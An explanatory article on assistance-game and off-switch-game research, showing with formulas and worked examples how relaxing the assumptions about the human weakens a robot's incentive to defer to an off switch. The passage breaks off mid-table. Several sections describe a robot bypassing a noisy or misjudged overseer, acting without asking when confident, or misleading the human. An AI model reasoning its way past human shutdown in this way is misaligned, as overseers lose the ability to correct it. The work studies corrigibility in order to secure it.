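# What happened when assistance game research relaxed its assumptions about the human

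## The assistance game, the off switch and the idealized human

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a human and a machine working towards a goal that only the human knows. The machine is called a robot, whether or not it has a body, and the two receive the same reward. AI safety researchers use the model to study a problem the mathematician Norbert Wiener described in 1960: people who build a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. In an assistance game, nobody writes the purpose into the machine. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives three principles for this approach: the robot's only objective is to realize human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

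Alan Fern and colleagues published a forerunner of the assistance game in 2014, in which a digital assistant had to guess a user's hidden goal. They treated the user as part of the assistant's environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the human a second player with choices of her own, which is the form most later work uses. The model was first known as CIRL, after the paper's title, and "assistance game" became the usual name later. The same four researchers then used it to show that a robot unsure of its goal has a reason to let a human switch it off.

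Both results assume a human who knows exactly what she wants, never makes mistakes and is the only person the robot helps. Later researchers removed these assumptions, mostly one at a time, and found that some of the reassuring conclusions no longer held.

### The game

Formally, the CIRL paper defines a game by the following parts:

- two players, the human H and the robot R;
- a set S of states of the world, which both players observe;
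- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions;
- a set Θ of possible goal parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one and stays fixed throughout;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive;
- a prior P₀, known to both players, over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

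Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, choose actions, collect the same reward and see what the other did. Each player's policy (the rule for choosing actions) may depend on everything that has happened so far, but only the human's may also depend on θ. The value of a pair of policies is the expected sum of discounted rewards.

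Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a program watches someone act and infers a reward function that explains the behaviour. Applied naively, the older technique produces a robot that imitates the person. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a robot that watches a person's morning routine, adopts the inferred goals, and then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the robot should instead have the coffee ready while the person is washing. In the same interview, Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as the simplest base case of an assistance game, one that leaves out multiple people, changing goals and partial information.

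The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Suppose a person prefers tea, a pot of coffee is already made, and a robot will prepare her breakfast for the next month. Drinking the coffee today would be only a small loss to her, but a robot that watches her drink it may serve coffee for a month. Those cups count in her own total, so she does better by taking the trouble to make tea. The robot's total depends on the same θ, which it cannot see, so anything that narrows down θ helps it choose better. It therefore has a reason to watch, and to ask when asking is little trouble. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that teaching and learning appear here even though no one made them separate objectives. They also prove that an expert's ordinary performance of a task is not always the best lesson.

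### Best play and prior agreement

Since there is only one payoff, some pair of policies achieves the highest value, which the CIRL paper calls the optimal policy pair. Finding such a pair is extremely hard for cooperative games in general, where each player may hold private information (the problem is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time). The paper avoids part of this difficulty by imagining a coordinator who sees the information the two players share and gives each a rule. The human's rule lists what to do for each possible θ. Because θ is the only private information, the coordinator faces a single-agent problem with a hidden state, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of goals. Some optimal pair therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's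 current belief about θ.

No such coordinator exists. The optimal pair is what the human and the robot could achieve if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ. Without that agreement, they can fail even when each follows half of an optimal pair. Suppose the human can ring a bell once or twice and the robot then brings tea or coffee. "Once for tea, twice for coffee" is an optimal code, and so is the reverse. If the human follows one code and the robot the other, the robot brings the wrong drink every time.

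Richer codes convey more information than plain imitation but can fail more severely. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell imagined a person who is supposed to demonstrate a route through a maze but instead uses left and right moves as binary digits to spell out a reward function. The code can convey almost any amount of information about what the person wants, but a small mismatch between how the person encodes it and how the robot decodes it could leave the robot minimizing what it should maximize.

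Once the players have reached an optimal pair of policies, neither has a reason to leave it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that if one player changes policy alone, the result is another pair scored by the same payoff, and no pair scores higher than the best one. This leaves open how two independent players reach such a pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of several optimal pairs to future work and called the idea of programming both players with a set coordination policy "clearly infeasible in reality".

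Ten years later, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem directly. In its version of the game, the human and robot play many rounds and each learns separately. Over T rounds, the paper's algorithms achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the reward that the best joint policy in hindsight would have achieved, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore approaches zero as T grows. If the players start with a shared table that translates sequences of human actions into robot policies, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T, up to logarithmic factors. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, and most computer scientists believe they are not. The human in this model is still far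 from an ordinary person, because she runs a prescribed algorithm that works out what a central planner would do and then plays her half of the plan.

Engineers who want a working assistant usually fix a human model instead, a description of how a person with a given goal would behave, and compute the robot policy that does best against it. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) call this policy a best response. They used the method to train an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The method removes the need for an agreement with the human, but it makes the assistant depend on the human model. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may do badly with real people.

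### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to keep itself running because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a robot's utility function so that it would accept shutdown, but the best they obtained was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and turning itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the objective would give a robot a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

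Their game lasts one round. The robot has a possible action in mind, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; it can switch itself off, which is worth 0; or it can announce the action and wait, in which case the human either presses the off switch or lets the robot go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff:

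| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human does not press it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the human | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

This is a small assistance game in which U plays the part of θ. Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action proceed when its value is U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)·U] to the robot, where E stands for the expected value under the robot's belief. Acting at once is worth E[U]. The deference incentive, written Δ, is the gain from waiting over the better of the two alternatives:

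Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}.

By Theorem 1 of the paper, if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. A rational human lets the action proceed when U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise, so waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is not. The short proof compares this payoff with that of each alternative in turn.

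Waiting is better than switching off by E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good.

Compared with acting at once, waiting gains E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0), the expected harm that the human prevents by stopping bad actions.

Δ is the smaller of these two quantities. Neither can be negative, so Δ can't be either, which proves the first claim. If good and bad outcomes both have positive probability, both quantities are above zero and so is Δ, which proves the second claim.

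Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a perfect human, she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Waiting is therefore better by Δ = 9 − 7 = 2, even though the robot is 90 per cent sure that the action is good. This gain equals the expected loss that the human prevents, 0.1 × 20.

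Greater confidence weakens the incentive. If the chance of the good outcome rises to 0.99, Δ falls to 0.2. At certainty Δ is zero, so the robot gains nothing from the switch, though with a perfect human it loses nothing either. Δ is largest when the good outcome has probability two thirds, because acting at once is then worth nothing on average and the human's verdict matters most. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the same pattern for a robot with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) belief. In their plots, Δ grows with the spread of the belief and shrinks as its average moves away from zero. The theorem does not require a belief of any particular shape. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticized the original paper's distributional assumptions as typically unrealistic, but this criticism applied to the later analysis of humans who make random mistakes, not to Theorem 1.

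For someone who maximizes expected value, free information never makes a decision worse on average, because one can always ignore it. The result is an instance of this familiar fact, since the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive or negative. The argument depends on that link between the choice and U. If lightning rather than a person decided whether the robot stayed on, and it stayed on with probability p, waiting in the example would be worth 7p, which never exceeds the 7 from acting at once.

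The theorem has two limits unrelated to the human's abilities. First, the payoff table includes no penalty for waiting. If the delay from consulting the human reduced the payoff by more than 2 units, the robot in the example would go ahead without asking. Second, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

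### Eight idealizations

Together, the two papers make eight assumptions about the human that later work has relaxed. The papers flagged most of these in 2016, some more plainly than others.

| The human... | Where the assumption enters | What the authors said in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| is rational | she presses the switch exactly when U is negative | a "strong assumption"; the off-switch paper goes on to study a noisy human |
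| knows θ | she observes it before play starts | part of the definition, without comment |
| has a fixed θ | one draw lasts the whole game | part of the definition, without comment |
| teaches optimally | she plays her half of the optimal policy pair | the CIRL paper leaves coordination to future work |
| sees what the robot sees | both observe the full state, and she knows what the action is worth | uncertainty about the robot's plans named as a complication |
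| has goals inside the robot's hypothesis space | the true θ belongs to Θ, and the robot's prior is correct | "model misspecification" left to future work |
| is alone | there is one human player | a second human, or a group with competing objectives, named as an extension |
| behaves as the robot's model says | the robot interprets her actions with the right π | policies that are robust to a range of human behaviour named as a research direction |

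The assumptions that the human knows θ and that θ stays the same passed without comment. By 2021, Hadfield-Menell had doubts about both. In the AXRP interview, he said that whether they hold depends on what θ represents. If it is something like a person's deepest welfare, it may well be constant, but he called the claim that she knows it from the start "perhaps fishy". If it is how she feels from day to day, she may know it, but it certainly changes. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already studied a human who discovers her own preferences by trying things in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019).

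The off-switch paper is less clear about what the human sees. A footnote says that the human and robot may have different information, so even a robot that knows the human's utility function might need an off switch, because it could lack some fact that she has. The footnote considers only a human who knows more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) restates the original result as one about a fully informed, rational human, then lets the human and the robot each see only part of the situation.

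Other papers state the conditions more formally. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL robot shuts down when it should under four conditions, including that the human never requests shutdown needlessly and that the robot knows what she has observed. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that the theorem applies only if the designers have made no error in the robot's prior or in its reward function with θ left open. This is a problem because an off switch is meant for cases where something else has gone wrong. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an artificial agent might not value learning, and that one that does might not be certain of learning what people actually prefer.

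The eight assumptions also overlap. When a robot mistakes a careless human for a perfect one, two assumptions fail at once, that the human is rational and that the robot's model of the human is correct. It matters which of the two a paper relaxes, because a robot that knows its human is careless can allow for it, while a robot with a false model draws the wrong conclusion without knowing it.

### What to track

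Three properties make the idealized game attractive, and each can fail without the others.

The deference property is that the robot never expects to gain by bypassing the human's off switch (Δ ≥ 0). Theorem 1 proves this for the one-round game with a rational human.

The learning property is that the human's actions move the robot's belief towards her true goal, and in the idealized game it holds on average. Let b be the probability the robot assigns to the true goal θ before she acts. After an action a, Bayes' rule multiplies b by p(a | θ)/p(a), the probability of that action under the true goal divided by its average probability across all goals, weighted by the robot's belief in each. Averaged over the actions a human with the true goal would take, this ratio is at least 1. A single odd action may still mislead the robot, and the human's behaviour may never let it tell two similar goals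 apart. The calculation also requires that b be above zero and that p(a | θ) describe the real human, so the property can fail if the true goal is outside the robot's hypothesis space or its model of the human is wrong.

The human and the robot in an assistance game have the same payoff, so neither gains by misleading the other or hiding information. If the human tricks the robot into a worse action, she bears the loss herself. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the human has no incentive to lie about her preferences in their version of the off-switch game. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with the common practice of training AI on human ratings, where a system can benefit from fooling the person who rates it. The robot's payoff in an assistance game depends on the true θ, so it can't raise that payoff just by giving the human a false impression.

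For each relaxation, each property receives one of four verdicts. "Kept" means that the property survives the change without further conditions. "Kept under a stated condition" means that it survives if something further holds, such as a limit on how often the human errs. "Lost" means that someone has shown a case where the property fails, and no stated condition rules such cases out. One case is enough because Theorem 1 covers every belief the robot might hold, but it is little evidence of how often the failure would occur in practice. "Not tested" means that nobody has checked. This verdict is common because papers that measure how fast a robot learns often don't include an off switch.

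## Humans who make random mistakes at the off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human. In the same paper, they took the first step towards weakening this result by considering a human who sometimes presses the off switch by mistake or fails to press it when she should. Whether the robot still waits for her depends on how often she errs and how sure the robot already is of the right answer.

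### How accurate the human has to be

Take again the action that is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 7 to the robot, and waiting for a perfect human is worth 9. Now suppose that the human makes the right choice with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so waiting is worth

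0.9 × q × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 20 = 11q − 2.

Waiting is worth more than 7 only if q is greater than 9/11, or about 0.82. If the human is right 80 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 6.8, so the robot does better by bypassing her.

The same calculation works for other beliefs. Let G be the expected benefit from the cases in which the action is good (0.9 × 10 = 9 here) and L the expected harm from the cases in which it is bad (0.1 × 20 = 2). The human's accuracy must exceed the larger of G and L divided by their sum. Keeping the two payoffs and changing only the robot's confidence gives these thresholds:

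| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0 | 13.3q − 6.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 11q − 2 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 10.1q − 0.2 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 10.01q − 0.02 | 0.998 |

When the robot thinks its action has a two-thirds chance of being good, the expected benefit and harm balance, so it gains by listening to anyone who is right more than half the time. At 99 per cent, even a perfect human would prevent an average loss of only 0.2, while each good action she blocks loses 10. If the human ever makes mistakes, a sufficiently confident robot expects to lose more from them than it gains from her corrections, so no accuracy short of perfection is enough for every belief.

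### The noisy human in the off-switch paper

People are less likely to overlook a disaster than to misjudge a near tie, and a single error rate misses this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used a Boltzmann-rational human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She lets an action of value U go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β is the noise level. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her choices approach coin tosses. In the running example, a human with a noise level of 5 approves the good action 88 per cent of the time and the bad one only 2 per cent of the time, so waiting is worth about 7.9. At a noise level of 10 she approves them 73 and 12 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 6.3, and the robot acts without her. The change comes at a noise level of about 7.5.

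For a general result, the paper assumes that the robot's belief about U is Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Theorem 2 then gives the deference incentive as

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

The benefit of consulting the human is σ² · E[π′(U)]. The variance σ² is large when the robot is unsure about U. The slope π′(U) measures how much more likely she is to approve when the action gets slightly better, and its average is a rough measure of her rationality. If the average slope is zero, consulting her does not help. If it is negative, she tends to approve worse actions more readily, and the robot should never wait for her.

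The product |μ| · Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if the human's corrections came at random. C is the event that the human corrects the robot by overriding its best guess. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, and the human corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, and the human corrects it by letting it go ahead.

The formula follows from a standard identity for Gaussian variables, E[U·f(U)] = μ·E[f(U)] + σ²·E[f′(U)], with the human's policy π as f. When μ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act at once, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²·E[π′(U)] − μ·(1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she presses the switch. When μ is negative, the robot's best alternative is to switch itself off, which is worth 0, and the same steps give the result.

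Theorem 2 does not directly show how much noise is too much, because β affects both the slope and the probability of a correction. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact boundary. The robot does at least as well by waiting if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

For positive μ, the proof rewrites Δ as a negative number times the average of U / (e^(U/2β) + e^(−U/2β)) over a bell curve shifted to centre on μ − σ²/(2β). The function takes opposite values at U and −U, so its average is zero when the centre is at zero. If the centre is above zero, the average is positive, so Δ is negative and the robot stops waiting.

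The belief in the running example has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 9. The noise limit for a Gaussian belief with the same mean and standard deviation is 81/14, or about 5.8, compared with 7.5 for the original two-valued belief, so the limit also depends on the shape of the belief. If the robot's confidence in the good outcome rises to 99 per cent, the limit for the matching Gaussian drops to about 0.46.

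This boundary applies to a single robot. Agrawal and colleagues also describe two robots that each control an advertising campaign under one noisy manager. Each robot expects its own campaign to make a little money and the other's to lose a little, and each would wait for the manager if the other robot were off. When both are on and neither randomizes, the only stable outcome is for both to launch without asking, because waiting would give the manager the option of running only the other campaign. A perfectly rational manager would remove the problem, since she would always choose the best available outcome.

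The off-switch paper's example of a justified refusal is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, so σ is small and μ is positive. The toddler could hardly understand a fault in the driving, let alone respond to it, so β is large. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the toddler has a limited capacity to reason. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

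If μ is negative and the human is too noisy, the robot switches itself off instead of waiting for the human. It is then useless, but there is no action for anyone to stop. The dangerous failures occur when μ is positive and the robot acts without waiting.

### Too much certainty and too much doubt

Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper shows that a robot certain of U, the value of its action, waits for the human only if she is perfectly rational. Any chance that she will make a mistake gives the robot a reason to bypass the switch. If π(U) is the chance that she allows the action, waiting loses U · (1 − π(U)) when the action is good and |U| · π(U) when it is bad. (The paper swaps these two cases, but its conclusion is right.) For example, a robot certain that an action is worth +10 expects 9.9 from waiting for a human who is right 99 per cent of the time, and 10 from acting without her.

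Designers might respond by making the robot more doubtful than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this with a model of a designer who builds a robot for customers she has not met. She knows from market research how U varies among customers, and each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of their own U. The designer can make the robot more deferential by programming it to treat these indications as noisier than they are.

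In the paper's calculations, the customer gains most from the game when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence. If the robot is more uncertain than that, it defers more and she does worse. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. A robot that knows almost nothing about her preferences will ask for permission, but it cannot tell which action to propose.

### Any belief and any pattern of mistakes

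Real beliefs need not be bell-shaped, and real mistakes need not follow the Boltzmann formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, by Tobias Wängberg and four co-authors, drops both assumptions and shows that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is good;
- g, its average benefit when it is good;
- h, its average harm when it is bad, written as a positive number;
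- r₊, the probability that the human chooses correctly when it is good;
- r₋, the probability that she chooses correctly when it is bad.

If the robot waits, the action goes ahead when it is good and the human is right, or when it is bad and she is wrong. Waiting is therefore worth

p · r₊ · g − (1 − p) · (1 − r₋) · h.

The paper's main theorem has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, although the proof has the correct term. In the running example, the printed formula gives waiting for a perfect human a value of 7, the same as acting at once, but the correct value is 9. The corollary that follows the theorem has a related error. As printed, it implies that a robot never prefers acting at once to waiting, however bad the human's judgement.

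Subtracting the correct value from the value of acting at once gives a simple rule. Acting at once is better than waiting if

p · (1 − r₊) · g > (1 − p) · r₋ · h.

The robot goes ahead if the benefits the human would wrongly block outweigh the harms she would rightly prevent. Setting both r₊ and r₋ to q in the running example gives the threshold of 9/11 again.

Under this rule, a robot that leans towards acting will defer to an overseer who approves almost everything but bypass one who blocks actions too often. In the running example, a human who catches every bad action still loses the robot's deference if she blocks more than two ninths (about 22 per cent) of the good ones. A human who never blocks a good action keeps it even if she catches only one bad action in a hundred.

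### Mistakes, messages and options that are hard to compare

Game theory usually assumes rational players. To use its methods, Wängberg and colleagues represent a fallible human as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes the true one and sometimes its exact opposite. Benavoli and colleagues object that it is counterintuitive to model a non-rational human as someone who minimizes utility.

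The arithmetic is still correct despite this objection. When there are only two options, the wrong one is also the worst one, so a confused human and a malicious one press the same button. With three options, the human could mistakenly choose the second best, and the equivalence would fail. The representation is misleading about motives, though, because it treats the robot and a mistaken human as opponents in a zero-sum game when they want the same thing. Benavoli and colleagues also complain that the robot in this model never learns the human's preferences, which is a more serious gap in a model of assistance.

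Their alternative is a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message before the other player acts. The human's message is a list of comparisons. In their example about butter in a risotto, she might say that she prefers 6.5 units to 3.5 and 7 units to 5. The robot uses the list to estimate her utility function, then carries out a new option, keeps the status quo or lets her decide. Her comparisons and her decision contain random errors, which are more likely when two options are close in value.

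The conclusions match those of the off-switch paper. A robot that is certain of the utility function never defers to a human who makes random errors, while an uncertain robot may or may not defer. If sending messages reduces utility, a robot that is certain will not defer even to a human who makes no errors.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes deferred, with similar results for all three methods of tracking it. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty. The simulated robots were given the human's noise level, so the experiment does not show what happens when a robot has to estimate it.

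In another version of the model, the human makes no random errors but cannot tell two options apart if their values are too close. A robot that is certain of her preferences then has a reason to avoid asking her about near ties, but not about clear differences, because she always chooses correctly between those. Under Corollary 1, the robot has a reason to avoid asking in every case, because a Boltzmann-rational human has some chance of error however large the stakes. A further version gives the human several competing utility functions, so she may find that each of two options is better in some respect. The conclusions about deference barely change when one option is clearly better than the other. Otherwise, the robot cannot rank its own choices either.

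Some apparent mistakes come from the way people are asked. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a human who must choose between two options that she cannot compare. She may choose at random and give a different answer next time. She then looks irrational to the robot, even though she only lacked a way to say "I can't compare these". Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people decline to choose, and point out that companies usually don't give this option to the people who rate pairs of chatbot answers.

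Random mistakes also affect the shared-interest property. Benavoli and colleagues describe an exception to their proof that the human has no incentive to lie. If she knew in advance that she would pick the worse option, her best message would lead the robot to the same wrong estimate. They argue that such a message would not benefit her over repeated interactions, but leave the proof to future work.

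The robot may have a stronger reason to mislead, because if it expects the human to block a good action, it could raise their shared payoff by describing the action falsely. Neither the off-switch game nor the signalling game lets the robot do this, so neither tests the robot's side of the shared-interest property.

### Hearing the answer and ignoring it

A robot can receive a wrong answer even from a rational human. She may lack information that the robot has, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. Neth adds that the robot may mishear her, or may suspect that she is lying to it or to herself.

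In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −10 to 90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Even such a small error rate outweighs the benefit of asking, because Rob is already 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel and she would lose at most 10 if he is wrong.

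Neth uses the example to separate learning from deference. Hearing Alice's answer would never make Rob's decision worse on average if Rob could then do as it liked, but deferring means being bound by the answer. Suppose ε is 2 per cent and Alice says no. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants the hotel falls from 90 per cent to about 16 per cent. Rob would then believe that her refusal was probably sincere and correct, but if free to choose it would still book the hotel. Booking is worth about 2.8, because she would gain 45 on average if she wants the hotel and lose only 5 if she doesn't.

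The learning property therefore holds in a case where the deference property fails. If the robot knows the error rate, the human's answers still move its belief towards the truth on average. They move it less as the error rate rises towards 50 per cent, where they carry no information.

Neth also gives reasons why a robot might avoid learning even if the human never made a mistake. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. Designers might prefer a robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or one that works with ranges of probabilities when evidence is thin. Either kind can have good reason to refuse free information. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real robot would at best approximate it. Neth argues that if a robot has any chance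 of updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it should refuse to learn.

### Who judges the human's competence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say in their introduction that the robot has an incentive to keep its off switch "provided H is not too irrational". They attribute the robot's deference to its uncertainty about what the human wants and to the assumption that she is effective at choosing it. There is still dispute about how much safety a result with this condition provides.

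One view is that a robot that bypasses an incompetent overseer is doing its job, since it does so only when it expects her to be better off. We wouldn't want a toddler to control a car, for example. Neth accepts that the robot's refusal to be switched off is in a sense rational, and that it looks acceptable from outside if the robot's prior belief is reasonable.

That is a large proviso, because the robot compares its options using its own belief about the action and its own estimate of the human's accuracy. Suppose an action has a 0.9 chance of being good and the human is right 90 per cent of the time, but the robot puts the chance at 0.99. It calculates that acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting 8.9, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 7 and waiting 7.9, so the robot's overconfidence led it to bypass a human who was accurate enough to be worth waiting for.

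Designers turned to uncertain robots because they could not write down the right reward function. Neth argues that the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down, and that whether the robot defers depends on this prior when people's answers can mislead it. Benavoli and colleagues assume that both players know the prior, but concede that this is unlikely in real applications. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the case for deference also holds only for agents that have well-founded uncertainty about their objective and a correct model of humans. Neth thinks programming the robot to trust every answer would not solve the problem, because a robot with such a false model of people would do badly at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

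Neth answers the possible defense that failures would be rare by arguing that misleading signals are common and that one failure could do serious harm. In an example from Russell, a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that is confident in the plan and slightly doubtful about people's answers might carry it out without asking.

The toddler case is persuasive because everyone outside the car can see that the child should not be in charge. In the general case, the robot makes that judgement itself, and people want an off switch partly in case the robot's judgement is wrong. Theorem 2 is good advice for a robot with accurate beliefs, but it gives much less protection against a robot without them. The robot still defers if the human's accuracy exceeds a threshold set by the robot's belief, but in practice the robot will use its own estimate of her accuracy, which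 may be wrong.

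## Humans with systematic biases or limited planning

Many human errors are systematic. People underestimate how long a task will take, overrate their chances of success, or plan only a few steps ahead. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over time, so a robot that watches someone for long enough can usually discount them, but a robot that cannot see the person's goal may struggle to tell a systematic error from a preference.

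### How a bias comes to look like a preference

Suppose a woman walks past two food stalls every lunchtime. The first sells sandwiches, and the second, round a corner, sells curry. She would enjoy the curry 3 units more, but she never looks past the first stall, so she buys a sandwich every day.

Her robot assistant initially assigns a 90 per cent probability to her preferring curry by 3 units and a 10 per cent probability to her preferring sandwiches by the same amount. It assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with a noise level of 3, which means that she picks the meal she prefers about 73 per cent of the time. Each sandwich she picks therefore divides the odds in favour of curry by about 2.7. The probability that she prefers curry falls to 77 per cent after one sandwich, 31 per cent after three and 0.04 per cent after ten.

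Because her errors are systematic, more data makes the robot more confident in a false conclusion. If they had been random, she would have bought curry on most days and the robot's confidence in the correct conclusion would have grown. A robot that modelled her short-sightedness would predict a sandwich whatever she preferred, so its estimate would stay at 90 per cent until it observed her choosing with both stalls in view.

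Assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, but still misses the deadline. A robot that attributes this to a bias toward short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

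### Solving the game with a human who is not rational

The coordinator method from the CIRL paper produces a robot policy that is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. The method is also slow, because it searches over rules that give the human an action for each goal, and with A actions and n goals there are Aⁿ such rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) dealt with both problems in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

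They used the fact that the human knows θ. A planning program works backwards from the last step of the game. When it considers a plan for the robot, which consists of an action a_R now and a follow-up plan for each thing the human might do, it already knows what every follow-up plan is worth in every state and for every θ. It can therefore calculate what each human action a_H is worth to a person with a given θ:

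Q(s, a_H) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V is the value of the follow-up plan that a_H sets off. The state s includes θ. A rational human takes the action with the highest Q, so the robot's plan is worth

R(s) + γ · max Q(s, a_H).

Malik and colleagues modify the Bellman update, the step that planning programs repeat to work out values from the end of a task back to its start. Their version finds the human's response separately for each θ, without searching through her rules. They prove that the resulting policy is still optimal and that the change reduces each step's time and memory by a factor of about Aⁿ.

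To allow for a human who is not rational, they replace the maximum with an average over what she might do:

R(s) + γ · Σ π_H(a_H | Q) · Q(s, a_H).

The robot must know π_H, the probability of each human action given the Q-values, because the algorithm does not estimate it from the human's behaviour. For a Boltzmann-rational human, the robot must therefore know the noise level.

The rule must also depend on the Q-values, which are the true values of her actions, accounting for the robot's future responses. Malik and colleagues call this restriction broad, and it does cover many ways of choosing badly among options that a person values correctly. But the sandwich buyer misjudges the values because her planning stops at the first stall, so the formula would need her mistaken values as well as the true ones.

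The experiments used a cooking game in which the human and the robot each add one ingredient at a time, or wait, and only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the game with six in 0.31 seconds. Approximate versions of the new method handled up to seven ingredients, and the largest problem Malik and colleagues solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

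Another experiment tested robots whose model of the human was wrong. When a simulated human made random errors and did not try to teach, a robot with the correct model of her completed the right recipe 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for a robot that modelled her as rational. Whether the human taught the robot made a much bigger difference than how the robot modelled her errors. A further test gave some humans a bias towards waiting by adding 0.25 to their payoff each time they waited. This is effectively a private preference rather than a planning error, so the human and the robot no longer have quite the same payoff.

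### Known biases and mistaken ones

How much a robot loses by mistaking a human's bias for noise depends on the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared eight kinds of irrationality by altering the Bellman update that a rational planner would use. They simulated the humans because researchers don't know a real person's reward function and so can't check a robot's inferences against it.

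| Part of the calculation they changed | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann-rational noise |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
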